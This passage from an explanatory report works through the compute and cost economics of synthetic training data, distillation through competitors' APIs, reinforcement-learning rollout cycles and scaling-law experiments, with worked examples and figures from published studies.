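N = active parameters of the model in training
S = synthetic tokens kept
D = all training tokens, counting repeats
p = share of the output that passes the filters
```

Developers do work on this scale. One example is Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens of text. DatologyAI says it generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model, on clusters of up to 2,048 H100s, and combined them with 12 trillion tokens of web text. According to The Decoder, the synthetic data consisted of 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten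 web text, about 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code. The Decoder counts all of this within the 17 trillion, but DatologyAI's figures add up to 20 trillion. If Arcee sampled evenly from that pool, the model saw closer to 7 trillion synthetic tokens than 8 trillion.

Generating 8 trillion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a tenth of the FLOP used to train Trinity, if none are rejected. The 2,048 chips could generate them in about a week at 10% utilisation. With the 100-billion-parameter model from the example, generating the tokens would take more FLOP than the whole training run.

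### How much rewritten text helps

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran one of the largest controlled comparisons of web and synthetic training data. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of web text, synthetic text or a mixture of the two. They measured each model's validation loss, its average error in predicting text it wasn't trained on.

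Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. A mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone at the larger data budgets. Textbook-style text alone did notably worse than web text. A mixture with one-third textbook-style text overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did not.

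*BeyondWeb* reports a gain of similar size. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks with DatologyAI's mixture and 56.6% with RedPajama, a large collection of web text. The model trained on DatologyAI's mixture needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the RedPajama model's final score, a 7.7-fold speed-up. DatologyAI sells this kind of data, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

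Both comparisons use a baseline that is easy to beat. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, and RedPajama has had little filtering. A developer that already selects its web text carefully has less to gain.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used better baselines. For each test, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Training only on the original web text gave a score of 11.82, and rewriting half of it as maths problems with solutions raised the score to 15.31. Rewriting it as tables, question lists or tutorials also beat DCLM, the best web-only collection in the study, which scored 13.77. Badly chosen web text scored only 8.83, so choosing better web text can matter more than rewriting it.

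They also varied the size of the generator:

| Model in training | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 billion parameters | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Increasing the generator's size beyond 1 billion parameters did not consistently improve the scores. Those in the middle row vary by more than a point with no clear pattern, so smaller differences may be noise. Larger generators did use much more compute. By the formula above, the 1-billion-parameter generator added about 14% to the compute for training the 1.2-billion-parameter model, while the 27-billion-parameter generator added nearly four times as much compute as the training itself.

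The limit was somewhat higher in other experiments. Kang and colleagues got better results with an 8-billion-parameter generator than with a 3-billion one, but no further improvement with 70 billion. *BeyondWeb* found little gain above 3 billion. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, one complicated prompt, which asked the generator to plan before rewriting, worked better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion. A limit between 1 and 8 billion makes sense for rewriting, because the page supplies the knowledge, but it may not apply to generators that write from their own knowledge or solve difficult problems.

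A model can learn more from a rewritten web page than from the original, and *BeyondWeb* tested whether this is because rewriting packs more information into each token. Training on plain summaries raised average accuracy from 45.5% to 46.7%, nearly as much as training on Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a larger model. DatologyAI's full method reached 50.4%, so density explains only part of the gain. Style may explain another part, because people mostly use chatbots in conversation but less than 3% of web text is conversational.

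### When to spend compute on data instead of training

The speed-ups above cover only training. *BeyondWeb*'s factor of 7.7, for example, compares the number of tokens used to train the models and excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic ones. The speed-up for the whole project is the training speed-up divided by 1 plus the ratio of generation compute to training compute, and the project saves compute only if the result is above 1.

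Including the compute used by a generator with 8 billion parameters would reduce *BeyondWeb*'s speed-up from 7.7 times to about 6.8 if all the generated text passed filtering, and to about 5 if only a quarter passed. Kang and colleagues used a generator with 7 billion parameters, and including its compute reduces the speed-up for their 1-billion-parameter models from between 5 and 10 times to between 2.8 and 5.6. Rewriting still saves compute in both cases, at least against these weak baselines.

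In the running example, generating data with the 100-billion model saves FLOP only if the data speeds up training by a factor of at least 1.33. To save money, the factor has to be nearly 2.2, because a FLOP costs more in generation than in training. Spent on more training instead, the $22 million would more than double the number of tokens the new model could read. Data from the 8-billion generator would have to speed up training by only about 9% to pay for itself.

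Once a developer has used up its good human text, training for longer without generating data means repeating that text or using worse text. *BeyondWeb* reports an accuracy of 46.2% after training on 20 billion tokens of fresh text, and 45.5% after training twice on 10 billion tokens. When the second pass was replaced with a generator's continuations of the text in the same style, accuracy returned to 46.2%. However, the generator had been trained on far more text and may have passed on some of that knowledge.

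*Recycling the Web* (2025) made a harder comparison, against twice as much good human text. Each model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 276 billion tokens, counting repeats. Models trained on 34.5 billion tokens of good web text and 34.5 billion rewritten tokens scored 49.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 47.2% for models trained on 69 billion tokens of good web text. The averages over 22 tasks were close, at 47.9% and 47.4%. Even equal scores would be useful to a developer that can't find another 34.5 billion tokens of good web text.

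*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) defines "effective tokens" as the amount of fresh human text that would give the same performance in a single pass, which makes them a good unit for such comparisons. If each synthetic token in the running example were worth one fresh token, the 100-billion model would produce the equivalent of fresh text at about $4.50 per million tokens and the 8-billion model at $0.36. The developer could compare those prices with the cost of licensing books or news archives.

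Some studies leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares paraphrasing with repetition but excludes the FLOP for writing the paraphrases, on the grounds that this work isn't part of the training loop and can run separately. That makes sense for studying how models learn, but generating the paraphrases still requires chips that someone has to pay for.

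*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that, with total compute fixed, adding a stage of synthetic data before ordinary pre-training never beat using all the compute on natural text, even when natural text was scarce and the models had to train on it repeatedly. The synthetic data included formal sequences, such as nested brackets, rather than rewritten pages, so the result doesn't contradict the studies of rewriting. Adding the synthetic stage to a fixed amount of natural text did help, which shows why a test that gives the synthetic data extra compute can mislead.

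In post-training, generating more synthetic data can stop helping very early. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. Synthetic examples improved a model's helpfulness quickly, but the gains levelled off well before $1,000. The same budgets bought only 76 to 769 human examples, which hardly changed the models. Human examples kept helping as spending grew, but even at more than ten times the cost of the largest synthetic set, they overtook the best synthetic result for only two of the three models. All the synthetic examples came from one 8-billion-parameter generator and one judge, so a better generator might extend the gains, but more chip-hours with the same generator probably wouldn't.

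A developer can also pre-train a model without using model-written text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion active parameters whose main pre-training run used 30 trillion tokens of human text. The team tried to remove AI-written material from its sources. The model scored 97.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. However, few developers have that much good text. The team also used its own models' outputs later, during reinforcement learning.

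All of these calculations assign the full cost of the data to one training run. A developer can use the same text for several models and for experiments, whereas the compute for a training run benefits only that model and its descendants. If four runs share the example's $22 million of text, the data costs $5.5 million per run. Generating data outside the run also complicates rules that set thresholds in training FLOP.

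### Model collapse

A model's output contains fewer rare words, facts and styles than the text it was trained on. If each new model is trained on the previous one's output, these losses can add up, a problem researchers call model collapse.

A much simpler case shows how it works. Take a "model" that learns only the average and the variance (a measure of spread) of 100 numbers. It generates 100 new numbers from what it learned, the next model learns from those, and so on. The numbers in a sample lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so a model that takes the sample's spread at face value underestimates the variance by 1% on average. If each new set replaces the old one, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. If each set joins the earlier ones, the loss in generation *t* is only about 1% ÷ *t*²:

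```
replace the old numbers: 0.99^100 = 0.37, so 63% lost after 100 generations
keep the old numbers:    1% × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) = about 1.6% lost, ever
```

The second line is the main reply to fears of collapse. Developers keep the human text when they generate more, and in this example the errors stay bounded as long as they do. Language models are far more complicated, so the arithmetic shows only that the outcome depends on what happens to the original data.

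Early research was more pessimistic. Kang and colleagues recount that Shumailov and co-authors described model collapse in 2023 in models that train repeatedly on their own output or on a mixture containing it. In 2024, Dohmatob and co-authors argued that even one round of training on synthetic text could sharply increase a model's prediction errors. In another paper that year, they reported collapse with as little as 1% synthetic data in a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. That result challenges the claim that including real data prevents collapse, since 99% of the data was real.

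Kang and colleagues found no such degradation with mixtures containing rewritten text, at the scales they tested. They estimated that, with unlimited parameters and data, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text would reach the lowest loss. Textbook-style text did show some of the degradation that the collapse papers predict. This difference is plausible because a rewritten page is still based on something a person wrote, while a generated textbook depends much more on the generator's knowledge and tendencies.

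However, their experiments covered only one round and models of at most 3 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens after several generations of models, each trained partly on the previous one's output. A developer can lower the risk by keeping its human-written text and using checkers that don't rely on the generator's own judgement, such as program tests.

The problem is hard to avoid entirely because the web now contains a lot of model output. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. They consider this very weak evidence that Z.ai trained on Claude's answers, since the model could also have learned the name from AI-written web pages.

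### Collecting another firm's outputs

A developer without a strong model, or without the chips to run one, can pay to send prompts to a competitor's API and train its own model on the responses. The competitor's chips generate the responses, so the developer doesn't need access to AI hardware for this step.

Many providers prohibit this in their terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which together made over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the firms had used resellers to get around this.

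| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What they targeted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce reasoning traces for training. It also used Claude to grade answers, in place of its own grader in reinforcement learning.

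Anthropic says it identified the firms from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It hasn't published this evidence, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the three firms, and the post defends export controls on chips. Denain and Wu consider the MiniMax claim consistent with MiniMax's relatively high share of spending on final runs, but they don't treat the link as established.

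Thirteen million exchanges are little data by pre-training standards. If each had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, as in the serving example, Claude would have written 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the example model's training text. At that example's invented prices, all the exchanges would cost about $170,000. Agent sessions can be much longer and Claude's real prices may be higher, but even ten times that would be little more than 1% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute.

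The buyer therefore saves very little on generation itself, but it benefits cheaply from the training and research behind the other firm's model. It may have taken years of experiments to build a model that can answer a difficult coding task well, and the API price covers only a small part of that cost.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because extraction at scale requires advanced chips. The numbers support only part of this argument, since training the model in the example on all 13 million exchanges, including prompts, would take about 0.6% of the FLOP in its original training run. A developer with few chips could do that, so limits on chips would do little to prevent this training.

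Chips matter more before and after the buyer collects the answers. The buyer first needs a base model good enough to learn from them, and pre-training one takes trillions of tokens, more than any API customer could collect unnoticed. Anthropic says distillers also use its model to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. The buyer then has to run its own model many times on each task. It also needs chips to serve the finished model to customers.

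Buying answers from another company's model has other limits. An API generally returns only the text, without the probabilities the model gave to every alternative token. A student model would learn more per example from those probabilities. The provider may also hide the model's reasoning, and Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's. The provider can close the buyer's accounts at any time. The buyer can learn from the answers what a competitor's model can do now, but not which experiments would produce a better one. Microsoft AI avoids other firms' outputs because, it claims, models built through imitation are less robust and harder to steer.

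## Generating attempts for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data by attempting tasks while it learns. A developer can't stockpile these attempts as it can synthetic text, because they become less useful as training changes the model. Many of the chips in such a training run therefore run the model to generate new attempts, which is the same work they would do when serving paying customers.

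### One cycle, and which chips do what

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe the usual cycle, which goes roughly like this:

1. A scheduling program on ordinary processors (CPUs) picks a batch of tasks.
2. AI chips run the current model, with the same software that serves customers, and write several attempts at each task. If the model uses tools, such as a code editor, CPUs run the tools.
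3. A grader scores each attempt. CPUs can compare an answer with the known one or run a program's tests. If the grader is itself a model, it needs AI chips.
4. The software compares each score with the average for the same task.
5. AI chips set up for training process the attempts forward and backward, and change the weights to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely.
6. The training chips send the new weights to the generating chips.

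Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a task succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Some methods also divide by the spread of the scores. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time, so on hard tasks it generates many attempts but learns little.

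The CPUs can form a large system of their own. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) how it trained a programming model in simulated workplaces, each a virtual machine with a full set of development tools. The company used CPUs in four regions, and each of its clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of these virtual machines.

### The example's cycle in operations and minutes

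Suppose the example's model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, with 20,000 tokens per attempt:

```
1,000 × 16 × 20,000                       = 320 million tokens
generating: 2 × 100 billion × 320 million = 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP
training:   6 × 100 billion × 320 million = 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP at most
```

Training takes three times as many operations as generation if the developer trains on every attempt, but fewer than generation if it discards more than two-thirds of them. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report spending about 4.5 times as many operations on generation as on training. Their software kept generating until it had a full batch of attempts from tasks with mixed results. By the two rules of thumb, their ratio corresponds to training on about 7% of the generated tokens.

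Suppose 1,000 of the example's chips alternate between generation and training. They hold about 62 copies of the model, with roughly 256 attempts on each. At the realistic speeds from the section on serving, each attempt gets a new token every 73 milliseconds, so generation takes 24 minutes. Training on all the attempts at 35% utilisation takes 9 minutes. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the operations but 72% of the time, because the chips spend most of the generation time reading weights from memory. One cycle of both costs about $1,100. The generation time is realistic, since *SortedRL* (2026) gives 15 to 20 minutes as typical for a model with 32 billion parameters.

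More chips would hardly help. If all 10,000 worked on the same cycle, each copy of the model would generate only 26 attempts, but its chips would still read nearly all the weights for every token. Generation would take 21 minutes instead of 24, training would take less than a minute, and the cycle would cost $7,400. A developer with that many chips would do better to attempt more tasks per cycle or use most of the chips for something else.

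This calculation assumes that all attempts are equally long. If one attempt runs to 60,000 tokens, it takes about 8 minutes longer than the others, even though its copy of the model speeds up once the others finish. The chips holding the other copies sit idle during that time.

Real attempts vary at least this much. In the tasks that *RollPacker* (2025) examined, three-quarters of the answers had no more than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest had up to 16,000. In a test of a 7-billion-parameter model in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99% of requests finished within 30 seconds, while the last took about 88. In one step that *History Rhymes* (2025) monitored, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

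### Measured shares of time

*TAILROLL* (2026) reports that generation took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second cycle, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Its method for handling long attempts cut generation time by a third, which shortened the whole cycle by 22%. The table compares these timings with other measurements of synchronous training, in which the weight update waits for the whole batch.

| Source | Workload | Generation's share of time |
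| --- | --- | --- |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Answers of the length typical in production | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Longer reasoning | 58% |
| *TAILROLL* | Up to 16,000 tokens | 62% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7-billion-parameter model | 64% |
| *RollPacker* | Three kinds of task, up to 16,000 tokens | about 70% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code model, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | Maths model, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
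| *History Rhymes* | 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

Generation's share of the time depends on the model, the tasks and the software, but it tends to be larger when answers are longer. Most of these papers propose ways to speed up generation, which gave the researchers a reason to choose workloads in which it dominates. The lowest figures come from a survey, where that reason was weaker. Even so, generation was the largest part of the cycle in every case. Grading took 5 to 13% of the time in *RollPacker* and could take more when the tests are slow.

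### Letting generation run ahead

In asynchronous training, some chips only generate attempts and others only train the model. The generating chips keep working with the old weights while the training chips produce new ones.

Asynchronous training saves chip-hours because chips don't have to wait for the longest attempt to finish. When a short attempt ends, the software starts another in its place. Separating the jobs does not save chip-hours by itself. In the example, 1,000 generating chips and about 380 training chips would both need 24 minutes per cycle, which uses the same number of chip-hours as before. With the 60,000-token attempt included, however, the synchronous cycle takes 41 minutes, and asynchronous training needs nearly a fifth fewer chip-hours.

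In practice the gains can be larger, because many attempts run long. Gholipour and colleagues list a 2.77-fold increase in throughput for AReaL, an asynchronous system. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on Z.ai's model, says that synchronous training left chips idle for long periods during agent tasks, so Z.ai separated generation from training.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that also updated the weights in the middle of attempts. The generating chips paused, loaded the new weights and resumed generation, so several versions of the model could contribute to one attempt. Each cycle took about 1,500 seconds, and would have taken more than twice as long without these updates. The run used 44 servers for generation and 16 for training, each with eight H200s, so training used 27% of the chips, almost the same share as in the example.

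The model may learn from attempts it would no longer make. The software can correct for this by comparing how likely the current model and the old one are to write each token. If the current model is three times as likely to write a token, the ratio is 3 and the token counts three times as much. Very large ratios let a few tokens dominate an update and can ruin the model, so developers limit them. Senghaas and colleagues ignored tokens with ratios outside a range of 0.5 to 5, and discarded attempts that more than eight versions of the model had worked on.

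*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that a strict limit on the age of attempts makes chips wait again, while a loose one means training on older attempts. It isn't clear how much delay is safe. Jaghouar and colleagues found that attempts up to four updates old did no harm, but they tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a context of only 2,048 tokens. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that training becomes more fragile as attempts get older, which can threaten the later stages of a run. Long agent tasks are the hardest case, since the weights may change several times before one attempt ends.

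Short attempts finish first, so the first batches of a run contain too many of them, and the model may learn a false connection between length and success. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing attempts by length and age to avoid this.

### Using serving chips and scattered sites

Chips that generate attempts don't need to exchange results with chips at other sites. They receive tasks and weights and send back text, so they can be far from the training cluster. The text comes to little more than a gigabyte per cycle in the example, but the size of the weights is an obstacle. The model's 1 TB would take over two hours to cross a link of 1 gigabit per second, and the cycle lasts only 24 minutes.

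Developers can avoid most of this transfer because reinforcement learning changes the weights very little. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that only 1 to 3% of a model's parameters changed in each update. Many of the adjustments were too small to show up in the 16-bit copy that the generating chips use. Sending only the changes reduced the transfer 79-fold for an 8-billion-parameter model. With the same reduction, the weights in the example would cross the link in less than two minutes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a reduction of over 100-fold in a test on the public internet.

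In 2025, the startup Prime Intellect had tried distributed reinforcement learning without this method. For INTELLECT-2, it let anyone with suitable hardware generate attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters, while a trusted cluster updated the weights. Sending the full 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes on average, but the training chips were seldom idle because generation ran ahead of training. Since contributors might cheat by running a model that needed less computing power, Prime Intellect used other chips to check samples of their work.

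The logistics worked, but the model improved only slightly. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the starting model, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained its next model, the larger INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster of 512 H200s.

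Cursor's Composer 2 is much stronger evidence that scattered sites can work. It started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, so it is about as large as the example's model. Cursor generated the attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe, run with the inference company Fireworks AI. The changes to the weights took up only a few gigabytes per update, and the clusters downloaded them from ordinary cloud storage. The model scored 73.7 on a public programming benchmark, compared with 65.1 for Kimi K2.5, though it had also received additional pre-training on code.

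Ruan and colleagues tested cheaper and less uniform hardware, giving slower chips smaller batches so that all the chips finished in time. Their system, spread over up to four regions, came within 8.91% of the speed of a single well-connected data centre. It also processed 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar as reserved clusters with fast links. But their models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and each would fit on one H100, whereas each site generating attempts for the example's model would need at least 16 H100s.

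A developer can also use its own serving chips when customer demand is low. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) mentions a system, ROSE, that uses serving chips to generate attempts. In the example's split, such chips, including those sold only for inference, could do almost three-quarters of the work. This complicates export rules that treat inference and training differently.

Mixing hardware carries a risk that ordinary serving doesn't. Two systems can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and the training software may treat the difference as a change in the model. Senghaas and colleagues warn that this can crash a run after several days. Cursor found that using a faster but less exact form of division in its 4-bit arithmetic made training fail after about a hundred updates. All of these runs still needed a central cluster of training chips with fast links.

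### How large reinforcement learning has become

Estimates of how much compute reinforcement learning uses relative to pre-training are rough. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel wrote that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training. They put Google's share for Gemini 2.5 Pro at probably less than 5%, and thought it had risen for Gemini 3. These are analysts' estimates rather than company disclosures, and post-training includes more than reinforcement learning. They also say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI probably spent a larger share on post-training.

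Reinforcement learning can cost much more than 5% as much as pre-training even if it uses only 5% as many operations. In the example, 5% of the FLOP for pre-training is enough for about 2,300 cycles. At $1,100 each, they cost $2.6 million, or 14% of the $19 million for pre-training. Reinforcement learning would cost as much as pre-training if it used a little over a third as many operations. The example's synchronous cycle reaches a utilisation of 13%, which fits only the higher of Denain and Wu's two ranges for reinforcement learning, and the cost would be greater at a utilisation in the lower range.

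The 2,300 cycles would take 55 days on 1,000 chips and 36 days on all 10,000, so a larger fleet wouldn't finish the run much sooner. The developer would also need 2.3 million tasks if it followed Cursor's rule of never training on the same task twice. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Under Cursor's rule, that many tasks would last the example's developer about 14 hours on 1,000 chips.

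New tasks can cost more than the chip time. Kourabi and Patel say that a copy of a website for agents to practise on often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Two hundred would cost $4 million, more than the entire run in the example. A developer can reuse the copies for later models but must pay for chip time in every run.

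## Running capability experiments

Developers train models and compare them to find out which design, training text and settings produce the best model, because nobody can calculate this in advance. In the running example, a trial with a tenth of the active parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes 1% of the final run's operations. Each trial therefore costs about $190,000, and a hundred of them cost as much as the final run.

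### What developers test

The simplest experiment, called an ablation, changes one component and leaves the rest alone. *MobileMoE* (2026), a paper on sparse models small enough to run on a user's own device, reports typical hardware use. Each of its ablations occupied 64 H100s for 2 to 10 days, which would cost $6,000 to $31,000 at the example's rent. In one, the team tried between 1 and 32 experts, the blocks of weights from which a sparse model selects for each token, and chose 8.

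Developers also have to test changes together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several improvements that separate current language models from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. Multiplying the individual gains implied that a model with all the improvements would need 21.7 times less compute for the same result, but such a model needed only 7.9 times less.

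Other experiments search for settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A bad setting can make a good design look poor, especially in a small model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried settings at random and counted how many came close to the best result. For models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A researcher who wants a 95% chance of finding a good setting needs about 36 tries with the smaller model and 9 with the larger. The longer search still uses far less compute, because one run of the larger model uses as much as 1,024 runs of the smaller one.

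Trials of data mixtures are harder to judge. Researchers prefer to compare models by their loss, or prediction error, because it changes smoothly and takes little compute to measure. According to Lourie and colleagues, models with the same loss have about the same abilities even if their designs differ, but only if they were trained on the same data. Developers therefore need benchmarks to compare data mixtures, but small models score little better than chance on many of them.

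*delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a page describing an experimental model from the open project Marin, reports that accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOP of training compute, even as models assign steadily higher probabilities to the right answers. Marin therefore measures those probabilities and uses results from other models to estimate the accuracy they will lead to.

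Some problems appear only near full size. A developer can catch faulty machines and numerical errors before the final run by briefly training the full model as a rehearsal. In the example, a rehearsal on 2% of the tokens would cost $390,000. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, an account of pre-training at MiniMax, Sun recalls that the company discovered serious precision problems in its M1 model only during reinforcement learning.

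Developers also train full models that they never release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model it had planned to give away. Training an abandoned model can cost as much as training a released one, although the developer still learns from it.

### One idea on its way to the final run

Suppose a researcher at the example's developer proposes a more efficient form of attention. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system for testing such ideas, and the first two stages below follow that system. The later stages are invented, and the costs assume 35% utilisation.

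| Stage | FLOP | Cost | The idea advances if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small models, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^20 | $230 | It lowers the loss, and its lead holds as compute grows |
| 1 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 9.6 × 10^20 | $1,500 | The lead survives longer training and longer texts |
| 10 billion active parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | $190,000 | It still helps when combined with other changes |
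| Full size, 400 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 | $390,000 | Training is stable and the loss follows the forecast |
| Final run | 1.2 × 10^25 | $19 million | |

The developer also has to train the old design at each size, unless it already has those results. A thorough search for settings makes the first stage considerably more expensive. In the fullest version Wang and colleagues describe, the developer tries four to six model sizes at each budget and perhaps 16 combinations of settings for each size, which would cost $15,000 to $22,000.

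Cheap early stages let a developer consider many more ideas. If 1,000 ideas enter the first stage, 100 the second, 10 the third and 2 the fourth, the tests cost about $3.1 million in total. Running the third-stage trial on all 1,000 ideas would cost $193 million.

A developer could save more compute by stopping each trial as soon as one design takes the lead, but Wang and colleagues warn that the ranking can reverse near the end of training, when the learning rate falls. They therefore compare only finished runs.

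### Predicting a large run from small ones

The largest model in the first stage uses 120,000 times less compute than the final run. To guess what will happen in between, researchers fit a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as compute grows. Wang and colleagues use this one for their simplest test:

```
loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)
```

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The numbers *a* and *b* describe how much avoidable error is left and how quickly it shrinks. Suppose three small models, trained with 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, have losses of 3.40, 3.10 and 2.86. If the floor is 1.90, the avoidable error is 1.50, 1.20 and 0.96, so it falls by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute. Continuing the pattern to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP gives a loss of 2.21.

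A curve with a floor of 1.80 also comes within 0.002 of all three measurements, but it predicts a loss of 2.17. This difference matters because, on the first curve, the developer would need about four times as much compute to get from 2.21 to 2.17. Lourie and colleagues found this problem in real data. Their estimates of the floor varied greatly between samples of runs, so they advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated loss alone.

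Before training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, a run of 10^23 FLOP, Marin registered a forecast of the final loss from a scaling law fitted to smaller models. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result, and Marin says it took 300 times less compute than the run. On the first curve above, an error of 0.2% at that scale is equivalent to about 10% of the compute. Forecasts this accurate still might not show which of two designs is better if they differ by only a few percent in compute, unless both forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

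*Meta Models* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast a much larger Marin run, for a model with about 535 billion parameters. The researchers fixed their forecast on August 25, 2026, using four smaller runs and measurements from the first 3.84% of the large one. With the smaller runs alone, their method had an average error of 0.079, about twice the gap between the two curves above. Adding the early measurements reduced the error. A developer can therefore learn a good deal from the start of a final run, but by then it has already committed the chips.

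The best-known failure of a scaling law affected a generation of models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper cited at the beginning, recommended increasing parameters much faster than training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and co-authors, who introduced the Chinchilla model, found that the two should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, developers who followed the earlier advice trained large models on too little text. Later researchers traced the error to choices that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and tune settings.

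The cost of a series of small runs depends mainly on the largest ones. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) calculates the cost of five runs at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of full scale, in both model size and data. Together they cost 55% of a full run, which would be $10.6 million in the example, and the largest accounts for almost half of that.

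A well-planned series of small training runs can use less compute than one medium-sized run. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the Ling family of models with up to 1 trillion parameters, reports that the Ling team's standard series of small runs uses 35% as much compute as its traditional method, which was to train one model on 400 billion tokens. The paper says the team can predict the final loss to within 0.01.

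### Dropping a good idea, or promoting a bad one

A developer may promote an idea that stops working at scale. This error eventually becomes obvious, and at worst it ruins a final run. A developer may also drop an idea that would have worked at scale, which usually goes unnoticed because nobody trains the large model that would reveal the mistake.

Both errors can happen even when every measurement is accurate. Define an idea's multiplier as the compute the old design needs, divided by the compute the new one needs for the same loss. A multiplier of 2 means that the new design halves the cost. If the two designs improve with compute at different rates, the multiplier itself changes with scale:

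```
multiplier at full scale = multiplier in the small test × (increase in compute)^k

idea A: 0.8 × 120,000^0.1     = 2.6
idea B: 1.3 × 120,000^(−0.05) = 0.72
```

Idea A wastes compute in the small test, so the developer would probably drop it, even though it would have cut the cost of the final run by more than half. Idea B looks good in the small test but makes the final run 38% more expensive. The developer can find the trend, *k*, only by testing models at several sizes, and only if the measurements are precise enough.

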